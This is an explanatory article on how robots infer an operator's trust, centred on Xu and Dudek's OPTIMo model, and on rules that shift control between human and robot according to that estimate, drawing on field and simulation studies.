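# Dividing control between human and robot according to inferred trust

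## Who holds control, and what trust means here

In trust-based control allocation, a robot estimates how far its operator trusts it and takes on more or less of the work as that estimate changes. The approach combines two older fields: engineering psychology, which studies why people rely on unreliable automation and switch off reliable automation, and control engineering, which studies how to combine a person's commands with a computer's while keeping the machine stable. In some systems, the robot also estimates how far it can rely on the human for a given task, called its *artificial trust*, and weights the human's commands accordingly.

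### A car on a gravel road

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), a doctoral thesis from McGill University, describes how four roboticists rode around a one-kilometre gravel loop at the Canadian Space Agency in 2014 in a car that steered itself. A program used a camera on the car to find the edge of the gravel and steered along it. The participant sat in the passenger seat with a gamepad and watched the camera picture on a laptop. The participant could steer by holding down a button, and releasing it returned the steering to the program. Other buttons raised or lowered the speed. A safety driver controlled the brakes and the emergency stop.

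The loop ran past trees, over narrow land bridges and alongside a water-filled ditch. Participants started as slowly as 2 km/h and worked up to 20 km/h, and the safety driver never had to step in. The average frequency of manual steering was 40%, where 100% would mean steering the whole way. After a passenger steered manually, the program adjusted its settings to imitate that steering. This changed how well the car steered, but not how much of the steering it did. The two are easy to confuse because engineers call both "adaptive".

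### Ways of dividing the work

The robot does the task while the human watches and occasionally steps in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs of this kind as giving operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Each press of the steering button was an *intervention*, in which the operator temporarily overrode the robot. In a *takeover*, the automation hands the task back and the human has to resume it.

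Steering in the gravel car was a case of *traded control*. Human and robot took turns, and only one of them had the wheel at any moment. Under *shared control* both sets of commands act on the machine at once, usually as a weighted mix:

$$u = \alpha u_R + (1 - \alpha) u_H$$

Here $u_R$ is the robot's command, $u_H$ is the human's, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share. If the robot steers 10 degrees left, the human holds the wheel straight and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the car steers 7 degrees left. Traded control uses the same formula, but $\alpha$ must be either 0 or 1. An *allocation rule* is the formula or threshold that turns a measured signal into $\alpha$ or into a decision about who has control. The signal was a button press in the gravel car, whereas a trust-based system uses an estimate of how much the operator trusts the robot.

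In the gravel car, only the passenger could start a change of control. When either side can start one, the arrangement is called *mixed initiative*. For instance, a robot that meets a fallen branch might stop and ask for help. According to *When To Seek Help* (2024), the robot should consider the operator's trust when planning such requests.

*Adaptable* automation changes its level when the operator tells it to, while *adaptive* automation changes its level on its own, for example when the operator's workload rises. Neither is guaranteed to reduce that workload. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation may only make the operator's load more diffuse, and concludes that designers must consider how transitions into and out of automation happen, as well as what to automate.

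A robot that changes its own level of control can also do it badly. Suppose it steers whenever estimated trust exceeds 0.6. If the estimate varies between 0.59 and 0.61, control flips back and forth. The usual fix is *hysteresis*, which uses one threshold to switch the mode on and a lower one to switch it off, such as 0.7 and 0.5. A second concern is *passivity*, which means that a system never gives out more energy than it has received. An ordinary spring is passive because it returns at most the energy used to stretch it. A motorised spring that stiffens while stretched is not passive, because the stiffening adds energy beyond what the person put in. Changing $\alpha$ while a person is pushing on the controls could add energy in a similar way, and engineers prove passivity to rule that out.

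### Levels of autonomy

The *autonomy level* is how much of the task the robot does without human input, from teleoperation, where a person commands every movement, to full autonomy. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set it out in ten steps:

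1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program so decides.
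10. It decides and acts alone, whatever the human wants.

No single step describes the gravel car, because its steering was near step 7 while its speed and brakes were at step 1. The passenger controlled the speed and a third person controlled the brakes. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by splitting automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which may have its own level.

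*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) argues that higher levels of automation do not always lower workload or improve performance, partly because operators differ. Automation can also leave a person *out of the loop*, meaning that they have stopped following the automated task and are slow to resume it. Mica Endsley and David Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels in a dynamic control task, on the idea that an operator who keeps some of the work stays aware of the rest.

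Kaber later criticized how people use the levels. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he holds that Level 3 of the carmakers' scale, conditional automation, should involve more human work than the Society of Automotive Engineers' definition gives it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. Sheridan himself doubts that "making a science out of human-automation function allocation" is achievable for system design. The scale is still a useful vocabulary, but an allocation rule that moves a robot "up a level" must specify which function moves, and the scale provides no criterion for when to move it.

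### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and self-confidence

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. They chose "attitude" deliberately, because rival definitions make trust an intention (a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody else) or even a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour here is *reliance*, meaning whether the operator leaves the robot in control or takes over.

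If trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, a robot can't measure it just by counting the human's interventions. An intervention is only a clue to trust, because something else may have caused it.

Roboticists define trust narrowly enough for a program to estimate it. Xu defines it as belief in another's competence and reliability, and sets aside worries about a robot's intentions; participants in the thesis had assurances that the robot would never work against them. They answered a single question, "What is your degree of trust in the robot agent's performance right now?", on a continuous scale without tick marks, which gave a number from 0 to 1. *Operator trust* here means how strongly the operator believes the robot will do the task well.

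*Trustworthiness* is how well the robot does the task, whatever the operator believes. Xu imagines a driver trying out automatic lane-keeping. When another car comes up aggressively on the left, her car swerves right, hard but safely, and she switches the system off. Her trust has fallen even though the car kept her safe.

An operator whose trust exceeds the robot's trustworthiness over-trusts it and is apt to misuse it. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of trustworthiness. It leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Trust that matches capability is well calibrated. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a chart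 of trust against capability, which works only if the two share a scale. A trust score of 0.8 on a questionnaire is not equivalent to a success rate of 80%, so over-trust is harder to measure than to define.

A robot that responds from moment to moment needs more than trust that is well calibrated on average. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *temporal specificity*, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability. A passenger whose trust is right for the lap as a whole may still trust the car too much or too little at every bend.

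In the gravel car, how much people relied on the program did not always reflect how much they trusted it. Some participants took the steering just before the stretch beside the ditch, although the program had been tracking the road consistently. In one session the user left the gravel to follow fresh wheel tracks across a muddy field because they wanted to go somewhere else. In another the user turned the camera, which upset the program's settings, and steered by hand until it had adjusted. Low trust does not explain the muddy field case, and it need not explain the others. People may also rely on a program they doubt, for example by letting it steer while they answer a radio call.

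*Self-confidence*, the operator's belief in their ability to do the task by hand, is the other big influence on reliance. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence lean towards the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In a 1993 experiment that the review describes, Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that performed exactly as they did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

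### The feedback loop

Trust and reliance form a loop even when the machine senses nothing about the operator. The machine's behavior affects trust, trust affects whether the operator uses the machine, and use determines how much of its work the operator sees. An operator can watch a program highlight targets without acting on its advice, but can watch a program steer only by letting it steer. Lee and See point out that a small initial difference can therefore grow. Someone slightly more willing to use the program leaves it on, sees it steer well and trusts it more, while someone slightly less willing steers by hand and never sees how well it steers.

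Trust also takes time to recover after a fault. In process-control experiments in the early 1990s, Lee and Moray found that a fault damages trust most when it occurs, and that the remaining effect fades roughly exponentially. Their time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

A robot that senses trust adds a second loop around this one. Suppose the gravel car sets its own share of the steering and cuts a bend too close. The passenger's trust falls; according to *When To Seek Help*, factors such as a robot's reliability and performance influence trust more than the surroundings or the operator's own traits do. The passenger steers by hand through the next two bends. An inference model such as *OPTIMo* lowers its trust estimate in response, and the allocation rule cuts the robot's share. The passenger now steers more and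 sees less of the robot's steering, so the next change in trust is based on less experience of it.

The robot can also act on trust deliberately. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clears a table with a person and continually estimates that person's trust on a seven-point scale. It moves plastic bottles first and touches the wine glass only once the estimate is high enough. A version that ignores trust starts with the glass, and a person with low initial trust intervenes.

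This approach depends on the robot interpreting interventions correctly. If the passenger took the wheel because of the ditch, a robot that infers distrust will give up the steering even though it was steering well. Xu acknowledges that the program on the gravel loop could not tell whether an intervention came from distrust or something else, and gives that as a reason for estimating trust explicitly. Whether an estimate can separate the two needs to be tested.

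### Kinds of evidence

Models and proofs can show whether the steering will settle if trust follows a certain equation and $\alpha$ follows a certain rule, but experiments are needed to test whether passengers' trust follows that equation. Most of the laboratory work in Lee and See's review used *microworlds*, simplified versions of real systems such as a pasteurisation plant. The researcher decides when the pump fails, so a drop in trust afterwards has a known cause. But Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and a participant running an imaginary pump has little to lose. Driving and flight simulators are closer to the real task and let a researcher stage the same emergency at the same moment for every participant, but participants still know that a crash will not hurt them.

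Field trials bring that risk back. When Xu later returned to the gravel loop with twelve people, many were visibly stressed during practice and kept to 2 to 6 km/h for most of the course, and only four reached the 20 km/h limit in later sessions. Xu suspects that the cause was the physical danger and the price of the research vehicle, over a million US dollars. The drawback of field trials is that they have few participants and loose comparisons. In the 2014 drives, which had four participants, the car averaged 9.35 km/h under the program and 8.76 km/h under manual steering. Xu takes the difference as a sign of growing confidence, but it could as easily have arisen because participants steered by hand on the harder stretches.

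Accident investigations cover the cases with the highest stakes. Besides the Royal Majesty, Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. Such cases show that misplaced trust can lead a trained crew into an accident. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody investigates the flights on which pilots trusted the autopilot just as much and landed safely. An investigator also has to infer trust largely from what the crew did, in the same way that the robot has to infer it from the passenger's use of the button.

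## A model that infers an operator's trust from interventions

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo, estimates an operator's trust from their interventions. Xu and Gregory Dudek, who supervised the thesis, published it in 2015. The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can measure directly. Every few seconds it updates its estimate based on the robot's latest performance and the operator's latest reactions. A controller can then use the estimate to decide how cautiously the robot should move.

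### The studies behind it

Xu began with an experiment in which 30 people at McGill supervised a simulated drone that followed roads across satellite pictures of farmland. Each session lasted under a minute. In some sessions the program made the drone track the road badly for ten seconds, either at the start, partway along a straight stretch, or at a junction. Participants knew that the program could not choose between roads at a junction. Trust usually fell after the first two kinds of failure but tended to rise slightly after the failure at the junction. Xu concludes that people didn't blame the program for a limitation they already knew about.

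Differences between people mattered more than anything that happened in a session. When tested on people left out of the fitting, a single regression for the whole group predicted changes in trust with a typical error of 0.19. Xu estimated that 95% of its predictions would fall within 0.37 of the change a person reported. That margin is wide for changes that can only range from −1 to 1, so OPTIMo has a separate set of parameters for each operator.

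The data for OPTIMo came from a second study, of 21 robotics researchers from seven Canadian universities. Each flew ten sessions with a simulated drone that followed highways, a forest path, coastlines and the edges of a fjord. This time nobody tampered with the drone's behaviour. Pushing a stick on the gamepad steered the drone, and letting go returned the steering to the program. Participants pressed one of three buttons to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt them. After each session they rated their trust on a continuous scale with five labelled marks.

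The more a person intervened in a session, the lower their trust rating tended to be, and this link was strong. The program's failure rate was only weakly linked to the ratings (p = 0.08). Participants flew every route twice and intervened about as often on the second pass, but their ratings had changed, so the same events did not produce the same level of trust.

### The four formulas

OPTIMo cuts time into short windows, usually of three seconds. Trust in window $k$ is $t_k$, and the program's performance in that window is $p_k$, the share of camera frames in which it produced a steering command. Trust drifts from one window to the next:

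$$t_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(t_{k-1} + w_0 + w_1 p_k + w_2 (p_k - p_{k-1}),\ \sigma_t\big)$$

The new trust value comes from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, the limits of the trust scale. The curve centres on the old value plus a constant ($w_0$), a term for performance and a term for the change in performance. The last term is included because several participants said their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable. The spread, $\sigma_t$, is 0.005, so trust changes slowly.

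The thesis's text defines $p_k$ the other way round, as the share of frames *without* a command. The model can't be using that definition, because the only set of fitted numbers in the thesis has a positive $w_1$, so trust would grow fastest while the program was failing. This report follows Xu's worked example, which treats $p = 1$ as good performance.

Even with the correct sign, $p_k$ is a crude measure. It records only whether the program found something to steer by, so it equals 1 even when the program follows the wrong road. People in the first experiment excused failures at junctions, but $p_k$ counts them like any other failure.

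The operator's behaviour has to correct for this. The chance that the operator intervenes in window $k$ is

$$P(\text{intervention}) = S\big(v_0 + v_1 t_k + v_2 (t_k - t_{k-1}) + v_3 e_k\big)$$

where $S(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $S(0)$ is 0.5, $S(3)$ is about 0.95 and $S(-3)$ about 0.05. The constant $v_0$ is the person's general readiness to take over. Negative values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ make an intervention likelier when trust is low or has just dropped. The last term covers reasons unrelated to trust, with $e_k = 1$ when, for example, the operator is moving the drone from one target to another.

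For the "trust gained" button,

$$P(\text{gained}) = \beta + (1 - 3\beta)\, S\big(\kappa\,[t_k - t_{k-1} - o]\big)$$

Here $o$ is roughly how big a rise has to be before the person reports it, and $\kappa$ is how sharply the chance of a report grows with the size of the rise. The model includes the misclick error $\beta$ because participants admitted to pressing buttons hastily when the gamepad buzzed. "Trust lost" has the same formula with the sign of the change reversed, and "unchanged" has the remaining probability.

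A questionnaire rating $f_k$, when there is one, comes from another bell curve centred on the true value:

$$f_k \sim \mathcal{N}(t_k, \sigma_f)$$

also cut off at 0 and 1, with $\sigma_f = 0.1$. Ratings are rare, but they are the only evidence that ties the estimate directly to the 0-to-1 scale. The buttons report only changes.

### From formulas to an estimate

The program keeps a whole distribution over trust. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into 300 bins and stores a probability for each. At the first meeting every bin is equally likely, because participants found it hard to rate a robot they had never used. In each window the program first spreads the probabilities out according to the drift formula. It then multiplies each one by the probability of what the operator did if trust were at that level, and rescales so that the total is 1:

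$$\text{bel}(t_k) \propto \int O(t_k, t_{k-1})\; P(t_k \mid t_{k-1}, p_k, p_{k-1})\; \text{bel}(t_{k-1})\, dt_{k-1}$$

$P$ is the drift formula. $O$ is the probability of the operator's actions. It always includes the intervention formula, and it also includes the button formula if the operator pressed a button and the rating formula if the operator gave a rating. Engineers call this *filtering*. It uses only the previous distribution and the newest evidence, so it can run while the robot is moving.

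The distribution sometimes has two peaks, as it might when the program keeps failing while an inattentive operator keeps pressing "trust gained". Xu recommends following the distribution's mean, because the most likely value can jump from one peak to the other.

The model has ten parameters that differ from person to person, with three for the drift, four for interventions and three for the buttons. Xu fits them by hard expectation-maximisation. The computer starts from random values and finds the history of trust that best explains a recording under those values. It then adjusts the values to make that history and the recorded actions as probable as it can, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. The whole procedure is run from several random starts to reduce the chance of settling on a poor solution. Because the recording is complete, the computer can use both earlier and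 later evidence to estimate trust at each moment, which engineers call *smoothing*.

Xu set the other quantities by hand for everyone. Letting the computer choose $\sigma_t$ as well made the model overconfident, so Xu picked the value that gave the best predictions for the same 21 people. This probably makes the results look a little better than they should.

### One update by hand

This example uses invented numbers and ignores drift. Suppose trust $t$ is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so expected trust is 0.50. The probability of an intervention is $S(1 - 4t)$, or $S(4 - 4t)$ if the target changes. The operator now takes the controls.

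| Trust | Chance of intervening | Probability of this trust level afterwards | Chance of intervening while changing target | Probability of this trust level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Each probability in the third column is the chance in the second column divided by that column's total, 0.92. Expected trust falls from 0.50 to about 0.35. An operator who was changing the target would probably have taken over even if they trusted the robot, so in that case the intervention is weaker evidence of distrust and expected trust falls only to about 0.47. A window without an intervention or a change of target would raise expected trust to about 0.56.

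Inferred trust falls by the smaller amount only if the program receives a signal that the target has changed. In the drone study it did, because the experiment's script changed the target at fixed places along the route. The passenger who steered the gravel car across the muddy field gave no such signal, so OPTIMo would have had $e_k = 0$ and counted the detour as evidence of distrust. The model can therefore separate distrust from other motives only when something other than the intervention reveals the motive.

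### One participant's numbers

Xu prints the fitted values for one of the 21 participants:

| Formula | Fitted values |
|---|---|
| Drift | $w_0 = -0.0089$, $w_1 = 0.0153$, $w_2 = 0.0029$ |
| Intervention | $v_0 = 131.2$, $v_1 = -157.1$, $v_2 = -9887$, $v_3 = 83.84$ |
| Buttons | $o = 0.0003$, $\kappa = 1277$, $\beta \approx 10^{-7}$ |

While the program works perfectly, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 every three seconds ($-0.0089 + 0.0153$). The first window of complete failure lowers it by 0.0118, and each further one lowers it by 0.0089. Trust therefore takes about 47 seconds of perfect steering to rise by 0.1 and about 33 seconds of complete failure to fall by the same amount. Xu noticed that trust also fell faster than it rose in many of the other participants.

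The intervention weights look extreme. If trust is steady at 0.8, the formula puts the chance of an intervention at 99.6%, and at 0.87 it is below 1%. But the random spread in the drift keeps trust from being quite steady, and the huge weight on change ($v_2$) means that tiny movements in trust greatly alter the chance of an intervention. Averaging over that spread gives more believable figures. In a window where the program has been working well, this person intervenes about 41% of the time if trust was 0.5 and about 12% of the time if it was 0.8, so an intervention is evidence of lower trust. In the first window after a failure, the chance is 99% or more at both levels, so an intervention is almost no evidence of how much the person trusted the robot beforehand. With a change of target during good steering, the chances are about 93% and 70%, so an intervention is weaker evidence of lower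 trust, as in the made-up example.

The fitted values for the button presses are odder, because they imply that when trust has not changed, this participant has a 41% chance each of pressing "gained" and "lost" and only a 19% chance of pressing "unchanged". "Unchanged" is never the most likely press for this person. The fitted misclick error is almost zero, although Xu added that term because people pressed "gained" and "lost" by accident. Perhaps this participant pressed carefully, or the fit may have counted accidental presses as tiny changes in trust.

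### How well it predicted people's ratings

Xu fitted each person's model to their first five sessions and tested it on the other five, using only filtering, as if the sessions were live. The main test was how closely the model predicted the trust ratings participants gave after each session. Xu compared it with other models, including a regression of the kind Lee and Moray had used for process control and the running total of button presses that Desai and Yanco had used in earlier robot studies.

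| Method | Average error (0-to-1 scale) | Participants with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updating every 3 seconds | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, updating once per session | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| Regression, fitted to each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Regression, pooled, with outside performance data | 0.14 | not comparable |
| Running total of button presses | no fixed scale | 8 of 21 |

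The pooled regression used outside data, the share of frames in which the target had left the camera's view entirely, which a robot working on its own would not normally know. OPTIMo did slightly worse than this regression in its real-time estimates and slightly better in its once-per-session estimates. A margin of 0.02 is small given that OPTIMo's error varied by about 0.05 from person to person. Regressions fitted to each person separately did much worse, probably because each had only five ratings to learn from. Xu later found an error of 0.14 in a study of 46 people.

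Only a third of participants had a significant correlation, even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). But each person's correlation is based on just five ratings, so it had to exceed about 0.8 to reach that threshold. The result is therefore too noisy to show whether the model worked for the other two-thirds.

A bigger problem is that OPTIMo's predictions used the trust buttons as well as interventions, and the buttons are themselves reports of trust, made every few seconds. The running total, which uses only the buttons, correlated with the ratings for one more participant than OPTIMo did. Xu's comparison has no version of OPTIMo without the buttons, so we can't tell from it how well interventions and performance alone would have predicted trust. It also leaves out the simplest guess, that people will repeat their last rating.

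In a separate test of predicting interventions, the model got 72% of windows and 70% of button presses right for the participant whose numbers appear above. Guessing randomly among the three buttons would get 33% of presses right. The 72% is harder to interpret, because always guessing "no intervention" would be right 75% of the time for someone who steers by hand in a quarter of the windows.

### Newer estimators

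Several recent models drop parts of OPTIMo that proved awkward, including the drift. With the fitted numbers above, trust rises when the program produces a command in more than 58% of frames and falls when it produces fewer. A program that produced commands in 70% of frames would push trust from 0.5 to 1 in about 14 minutes, unless the operator's actions pulled the estimate back. Real operators' trust presumably settles somewhere in between. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) object in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* that dynamic Bayesian networks, the family to which OPTIMo belongs, do not describe how trust stabilises with repeated use.

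Their alternative builds on *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), which infers trust with a beta distribution. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on a tally of successes, $\alpha$, and a tally of failures, $\beta$ (not the misclick error). The trust estimate is the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$. With 6 successes and 2 failures the estimate is 0.75, and one more failure lowers it to 0.67. If successes and failures carry equal weight, a robot that succeeds 70% of the time ends up with an estimate near 0.7.

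Guo and Yang's version updates the tallies only when a task ends, while Dagdanov and colleagues update them at every step. A robot arm learned from a person's demonstrations how to carry a tile past an obstacle, and a scoring function learned from the same demonstrations then rated each of the arm's movements. Good movements added to one tally and bad ones to the other, with a heavier weight on failure (4.54 against 3.79). They tested the method on one participant, a 25-year-old man who had worked with robots before. Over five test runs the average error was about 5 percentage points, against 12 for the task-by-task model, though the task-by-task model was closer on the first two runs. The participant reported trust only after each run, so the study could not check how the estimate changed within a run, which was what the method was designed to track. The formula also has no term for anything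 the human does, so the estimate would not have changed if the participant had grabbed the arm.

Whether to fit a model to each person is also in dispute. In a study by Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. They also reported changes in trust in steps of 5%. The model multiplies the old trust value by a number close to 1, then adds a term for recent performance and a constant:

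$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

$P_k$ compares the recent rate of finding survivors with the average so far. The three coefficients take one set of values when the team is doing better than its average and another when it is doing worse, so trust can fall faster than it rises, or the reverse.

Williams and colleagues then grouped people whose fitted values were similar. About 59% fell in a group they call ambivalent, 33% were pessimistic (quick to lose trust) and 8% were optimistic. Individual models had a lower worst-case error than one model for everyone, but the pessimistic and optimistic group models had lower worst-case errors still. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because people reacted differently in the second session and models fitted closely to the first predicted those reactions poorly. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the optimistic group had only about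 four people and so was less likely to include someone whose trust was hard to predict. OPTIMo may also overfit, since it fits ten numbers per person from five sessions. A group model would also spare a new operator most of the training, provided that a few minutes were enough to tell which group they belonged to, which Williams and colleagues have not yet tested. Like the beta models, theirs base their predictions on performance alone.

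*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) still infers trust from what people do, and treats it as a hidden state with two values, high and low. On each trial a person either lets the robot make a delivery or does it by hand, and the choice depends on trust and on how complex the delivery is. Complexity, like OPTIMo's $e_k$, is another possible explanation for a takeover. The next trust state depends on the person's last choice, the outcome, and how the robot responded if it failed. When the person delivers by hand, there is no outcome to learn from.

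*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for AI systems in general. It estimates a user's trust first from a questionnaire and then from whether the user accepts or rejects the system's outputs. Acceptances add to one tally of a beta distribution and rejections to the other, starting from tallies set by the questionnaire. If the questionnaire counts as two observations (an illustrative weight) and gives a starting value of 0.55, five rejections in a row lower the behavioural estimate to about 0.16. The tallies record only acceptances and rejections, so the estimate would fall just as far if the user had rejected the outputs for reasons unrelated to trust. According to the paper's appendix, the questionnaire also fails to reverse the scores for privacy concern and risk aversion, so a more worried user starts with a higher trust estimate.

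Some researchers want to infer trust from more than a person's use of the controls. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network in which overrides would be one of several signs of falling trust, along with closer monitoring, less delegation, greater physical distance and verbal frustration. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that machine-learning models could predict, from the body language of people working beside a robot arm, which robot movements they preferred in terms of trust. The robot could then adjust its speed and distance without asking. The researchers have yet to build and test a version that estimates one person's trust while the robot is moving.

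## Rules that turn inferred trust into more or less autonomy

An estimate of trust affects a robot's autonomy only through an allocation rule. The rule may compare the estimate with a fixed threshold, respond to recent changes in it, use it to weight the human's and the robot's commands, or use it to set how often the robot obeys the human. In a car with shared control, the same passenger would steer a different amount under each rule.

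| Rule | What it responds to | What it changes | Who can start a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Level of trust | Who steers | The robot, or the operator through an override |
| Trust shift | Recent rise or fall in trust | How fast and how smoothly the robot drives | The robot changes its driving, but only the operator can take the steering |
| Blending | Level of trust | Each side's share of the steering | The robot, continuously |
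| Graded autonomy | Level of trust in each robot | How often the robot refuses an instruction that conflicts with its plan | The operator, by giving such an instruction |

### Switching at a threshold

A threshold rule lets the program steer when estimated trust is high and the passenger steer when it is low. Suppose the rule uses the hysteresis thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, and trust drifts as it did for Xu's sample participant. If trust starts at 0.8 and the program then stops finding the road, drift alone takes about 100 seconds to bring the estimate below 0.5. Interventions may speed this up, but a passenger who intervenes has already taken the steering, so the rule matters most when the passenger has done nothing.

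That is also when the estimate is least reliable, because OPTIMo counts a window without an intervention as evidence of trust, and an operator who is too busy to intervene can look just like one who trusts the robot. Operators often have other work to do. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), for example, people tracked a target while supervising a robot that was collecting objects.

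If the estimate of the passenger's trust is too high, the program keeps steering badly, but an attentive passenger can still press the button to take over. If the estimate is too low, the car hands the steering to a passenger who may be answering a radio call. The second error seems worse because it requires someone to steer who hasn't asked for control.

High trust can lead to less autonomy. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes a system in which each robot by default plans its own route through a grid, moving from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, which is safe but indirect. If the operator trusts the robot to follow a path between two obstacles, and is not overloaded, the system switches to manual planning and the operator sets waypoints through the gap. The trust is in the robot's ability to carry out a plan, so high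 trust lets the person plan more ambitious routes. On the gravel loop, a passenger who trusted the car to hold a line could draw that line closer to the ditch.

A fixed threshold also ignores how good the operator is at the task. People tend to steer by hand when their self-confidence exceeds their trust, and *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) bases a rule on that comparison. The system switches between manual and autonomous control using scores that come from "objective and unbiased measures" rather than from anyone's feelings. In a simple version for the gravel car, the program might score 0.9 because it stayed on the gravel in nine of the last ten bends, and the passenger 0.8 for managing eight. The program would then steer, even beside the ditch with a passenger who dreaded it.

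In the terms used for the gravel car so far, that score measures trustworthiness. Wang (2018), in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*, likewise distinguishes "subjective trust" from "objective trust/trustworthiness". The aim is to divide the work as a person would, but without the person's biases. This avoids having to interpret interventions, but the rule depends on whether the scores measure the right thing. Staying on the gravel for nine bends is weak evidence that the car will stay on it at a sharper tenth.

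Saeidi and Wang also tried to change how people allocate control. They used nonlinear model predictive control, which simulates the near future, chooses the best sequence of actions, and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. In simulation, it gradually moved a person from their usual division of the work to a better one. *Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control* (Saeidi and Wang, 2019) later applied the comparison of trust and self-confidence to guiding mobile robots.

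Researchers have tested switching between autonomy levels on real robots, using triggers other than trust. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested a switcher for remotely operated robots in two experiments modelled on disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot in a realistic environment. The switcher drew on expert guidance, and either it or the operator could change the autonomy level during the task.

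### Responding to a fall in trust

Xu's Trust-Aware Conservative Control (TACtiC) puts the robot in a cautious mode when the supervisor's trust falls, regardless of the trust level. In this mode, the robot drives more slowly and steers more smoothly. Xu was concerned that a supervisor who kept losing trust would stop delegating and steer everything by hand. Xu considered two causes of lost trust, bad decisions, such as heading in the wrong direction, and unstable motion, such as the jitter that a blurry picture produces. Smoother steering reduces the jitter directly, but bad decisions still need the supervisor, who is supposed to notice the robot's hesitation and correct it.

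Every three seconds TACtiC takes OPTIMo's mean estimate of trust, $\hat t_k$, and computes a *trust shift*:

$$\delta_k = \begin{cases} \hat t_k - \min(\hat t_{k-5}, \dots, \hat t_{k-1}) & \text{if trust has just risen} \\ \hat t_k - \max(\hat t_{k-5}, \dots, \hat t_{k-1}) & \text{if trust has just fallen} \\ \delta_{k-1} & \text{if trust has not changed} \end{cases}$$

The five earlier values cover 15 seconds, about the average gap between interventions in Xu's study of 21 roboticists. Xu chose the form of the trust shift because people are known to rate an experience mainly by its most extreme moment and its end, and to recall recent events most easily. The signal compares the newest value with a recent extreme and leaves out everything older.

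Cautious mode turns on when the trust shift falls below a loss threshold and turns off when it rises above a gain threshold. Between the two, the mode doesn't change. Xu sets both thresholds for each person, using the sessions that trained OPTIMo. The loss threshold is the median of the most negative trust shifts from each period of manual steering, so about half of the interventions in training would have triggered the mode. The gain threshold is the median of the largest positive shifts between an intervention and the next press of "trust gained".

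While the mode is on, the program multiplies the speed by a fixed fraction $\Gamma$ and passes each steering command $\omega$ through a filter:

$$\bar\omega_n = a\,\bar\omega_{n-1} + (1-a)\,\omega_n, \qquad a = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\bar\omega_n$ is the command sent to the wheels, $\Delta$ is the time between commands and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. Xu prepared a mild setting ($\Gamma$ = 80%, $\tau$ = 0.5 seconds) and a strong one ($\Gamma$ = 60%, $\tau$ = 1 second). The program processed ten pictures a second, so $\Delta$ is 0.1 seconds. Under the mild setting, each output combines about 82% of the previous output with 18% of the new command. Under the strong setting, the split is about 90% and 10%.

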